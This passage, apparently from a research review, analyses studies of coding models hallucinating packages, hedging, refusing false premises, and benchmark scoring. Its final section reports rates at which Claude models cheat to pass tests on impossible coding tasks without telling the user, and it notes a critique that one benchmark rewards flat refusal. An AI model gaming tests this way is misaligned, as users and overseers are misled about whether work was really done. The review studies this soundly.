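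Dasu and colleagues suggest treating an exhausted token budget as a sign that the task may be impossible, but their own figures give little support for this. M3 ran out of tokens on 7% of the trap requests and 9% of the solvable controls, so running out doesn't distinguish between them. The rate was 14% on the theoretically impossible requests alone, but the difference between that and 9% could be due to chance. Most requests in everyday use are solvable, so an exhausted budget would usually mean the model had got stuck on a solvable task.

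It is also unclear whether reasoning is why M3 rejects so many fictional packages. Reasoning can help a model derive a contradiction or recall a theorem, but it can't reveal what is in a registry. At best, it gives the model a chance to notice that it knows nothing about a name. M3 rarely exhausted its budget on such requests, and gpt-oss-120b, another reasoning model, accepted all 22 fictional npm and Rust names. Testing M3 with its reasoning switched off or cut short would show how much the reasoning contributes.

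Long reasoning isn't necessary for a low overall hallucination rate either. Qwen3-Coder-Next, which Dasu and colleagues don't classify as a reasoning model, hallucinated on 27% of the requests, compared with 23% for M3. M3's advantage would be about five points larger if the unanswered prompts didn't count.

### From confident fabrication to hedging

Dasu and colleagues propose that models become able to spot a doubtful request before they become able to refuse it. Their main evidence is the share of hallucinations that come with a warning, which is 4% in the two models they call the oldest (CodeLlama 7B and CodeGemma 7B) and 29% in the three best (MiniMax-M3, Qwen3-Coder-Next and Gemma 4 31B).

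On this two-stage view, hedged compliance first replaces some of the confident fabrications, and refusals later replace the hedged compliance.

The percentages exaggerate the change, because the hedged share of hallucinations rises as hallucinations become rarer, even if models hedge equally often. If every model hedged on 8% of all requests, hedged responses would make up 9% of hallucinations for CodeLlama 7B, which hallucinates on 90% of requests, and 35% for MiniMax-M3. Calculating shares of all requests instead avoids this problem.

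| Response | Two oldest models | Three best models |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged compliance | 3% | 8% |
| Other hallucinations | 84% | 19% |
| Refusal | 4% | 58% |
| Grounded answer | 9% | 16% |

The biggest change is that models more often refuse where they would have hallucinated without hedging. Hedging increases much less and remains a small share of responses even in the best models.

If the two-stage interpretation is right, hedging should be most common in models of middling ability, which notice more than the weakest models but act on what they notice less often than the best. The overall counts fit this, since the other 12 models hedged on about 12% of the requests, more than either group in the table.

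The evidence is still weak. Across all 17 models, the correlation between the hallucination rate and the hedged share of hallucinations is −0.46 (p = 0.06, approximate 95% interval from −0.77 to just above zero). Even a clearly significant correlation wouldn't prove much, because the automatic effect also produces a negative correlation.

The behaviour labels are also uncertain, because the judge and the human agreed on only 28 of 42 responses. Random mistakes would tend to make the two groups look more alike, so they are unlikely to have created the difference between 4% and 29%, but systematic mistakes could have contributed to it. Stronger models may add more general caveats, and the judge, which had been told that the request was impossible, may have mistaken some of these for real warnings. Such errors could also explain the small difference between 8% and 12%.

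Dasu and colleagues also point out that hedged answers are about as long as refusals, with medians of 3,011 and 2,953 characters, while confident fabrications have a median of 2,239. This fits their interpretation, but stronger models may write longer answers in general. Comparing lengths within each model would control for that.

A better test would follow one model through its training. AbstentionBench comes close with its saved versions of Tülu 3, but it counts expressions of uncertainty and caveats as abstention, so it can't show whether warnings come before refusals. Liu and colleagues' experiments support part of the idea, at least in mathematics, by showing that a model can register a fault without acting on it.

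### Closed frontier models and false premises

All 17 models in the study by Dasu and colleagues have open weights, so the study leaves out the leading closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Churilov's tests partly fill this gap for packages that models invent unprompted, since four of his five models are closed. The evidence on false premises comes mainly from BullshitBench, a benchmark by Peter Gostev.

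The second version of BullshitBench has 100 questions that combine real terms in a meaningless way. Software is one of its five domains, along with finance, law, medicine and physics. AI Productivity illustrates the idea with a question about how the font weight of invoices affects a company's earnings. Three judge models grade each answer as clear pushback, partial recognition or acceptance. Arena, which runs public comparisons of language models, published the share of clear pushback for 88 combinations of model and reasoning setting. Some of the best results for each developer were:

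| Model | Weights | Clear pushback |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Closed | 91% |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | Open | 78% |
| Grok 4.20 (multi-agent) | Closed | 67% |
| GPT-5.4 | Closed | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Closed | 48% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Open | 13% |

Closed models are not always better than open ones. Arena found that among models whose sizes are public, larger ones tend to do better, but DeepSeek V3.2 is larger than Qwen 3.5 and scored far below it. Newer models aren't always better either. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 37%, lower than Gemini 3 Pro.

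Claude models improved at detecting nonsense prompts, from 43% for Opus 4.1 to 91% for Sonnet 4.6. The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts* dates the change to late 2025 and reports that earlier models from every developer accepted nonsense at least half the time. Arena concludes that detecting nonsense depends more on specific training choices than on scale. This is plausible, but the Claude results can't separate the effects of training and scale because Anthropic doesn't publish the sizes of its models.

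Arena reports that reasoning made detection worse in this benchmark too, for most model families outside Anthropic. GPT-5.4 scored 48% with reasoning disabled and 42% at the maximum setting, according to AI Productivity. A gap of six questions out of 100 could easily be chance for one model, but the pattern across model families agrees with the results for the open reasoning models in AbstentionBench.

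An independent critique, *BullshitBench v2*, argues that the benchmark's scoring rewards a tendency to refuse flatly as well as the ability to detect nonsense. A model that points out the fault but still tries to help may receive only partial credit, much as Dasu and colleagues count hedged compliance as hallucination. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the highest-scoring model, is also one of the three judges, which agree on about 80% of answers.

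BullshitBench is more relevant to theoretical impossibilities than to nonexistent packages, because a model can tell from the wording of each question alone that something is wrong. A high score doesn't show that a model would reject a plausible name for a package that doesn't exist. The published results also leave out models released after GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20.

Anthropic's own tests include false premises. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of third-party notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model did better than earlier Claude models on nearly every measure of honesty. Anthropic also describes hallucination as "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6. Both are general claims by the developer, with no separate results for invented packages or impossible algorithms.

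### Closed models on impossible coding tasks

Anthropic also gives its models coding problems that have no honest solution and measures how often they cheat to pass the tests. *Reward Hacking*, from the same set of notes, gives the results for Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and All Things How reports those for Opus 4.7.

| Model | Default | With an instruction not to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
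| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45.0% | 12.5% |

These problems resemble the contradictory constraints in the theoretical family. Cheating without telling the user is closest to task substitution, because the code may use only real packages and still not do the job. The results have no direct bearing on nonexistent packages. The remaining 55% to 87.5% of attempts are not necessarily refusals, because a model that doesn't cheat may respond in several ways.

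All the rates are multiples of 2.5%, which would fit 40 attempts per condition. If that is the sample size, the default rates of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 differ by only three attempts, which is well within chance. The instruction had a much larger effect on Opus 4.7, cutting its cheating from 18 attempts to 5. Opus 4.7 could therefore avoid cheating much more often than it did by default, just as the models in FPBench found more faulty premises when told to check for them.
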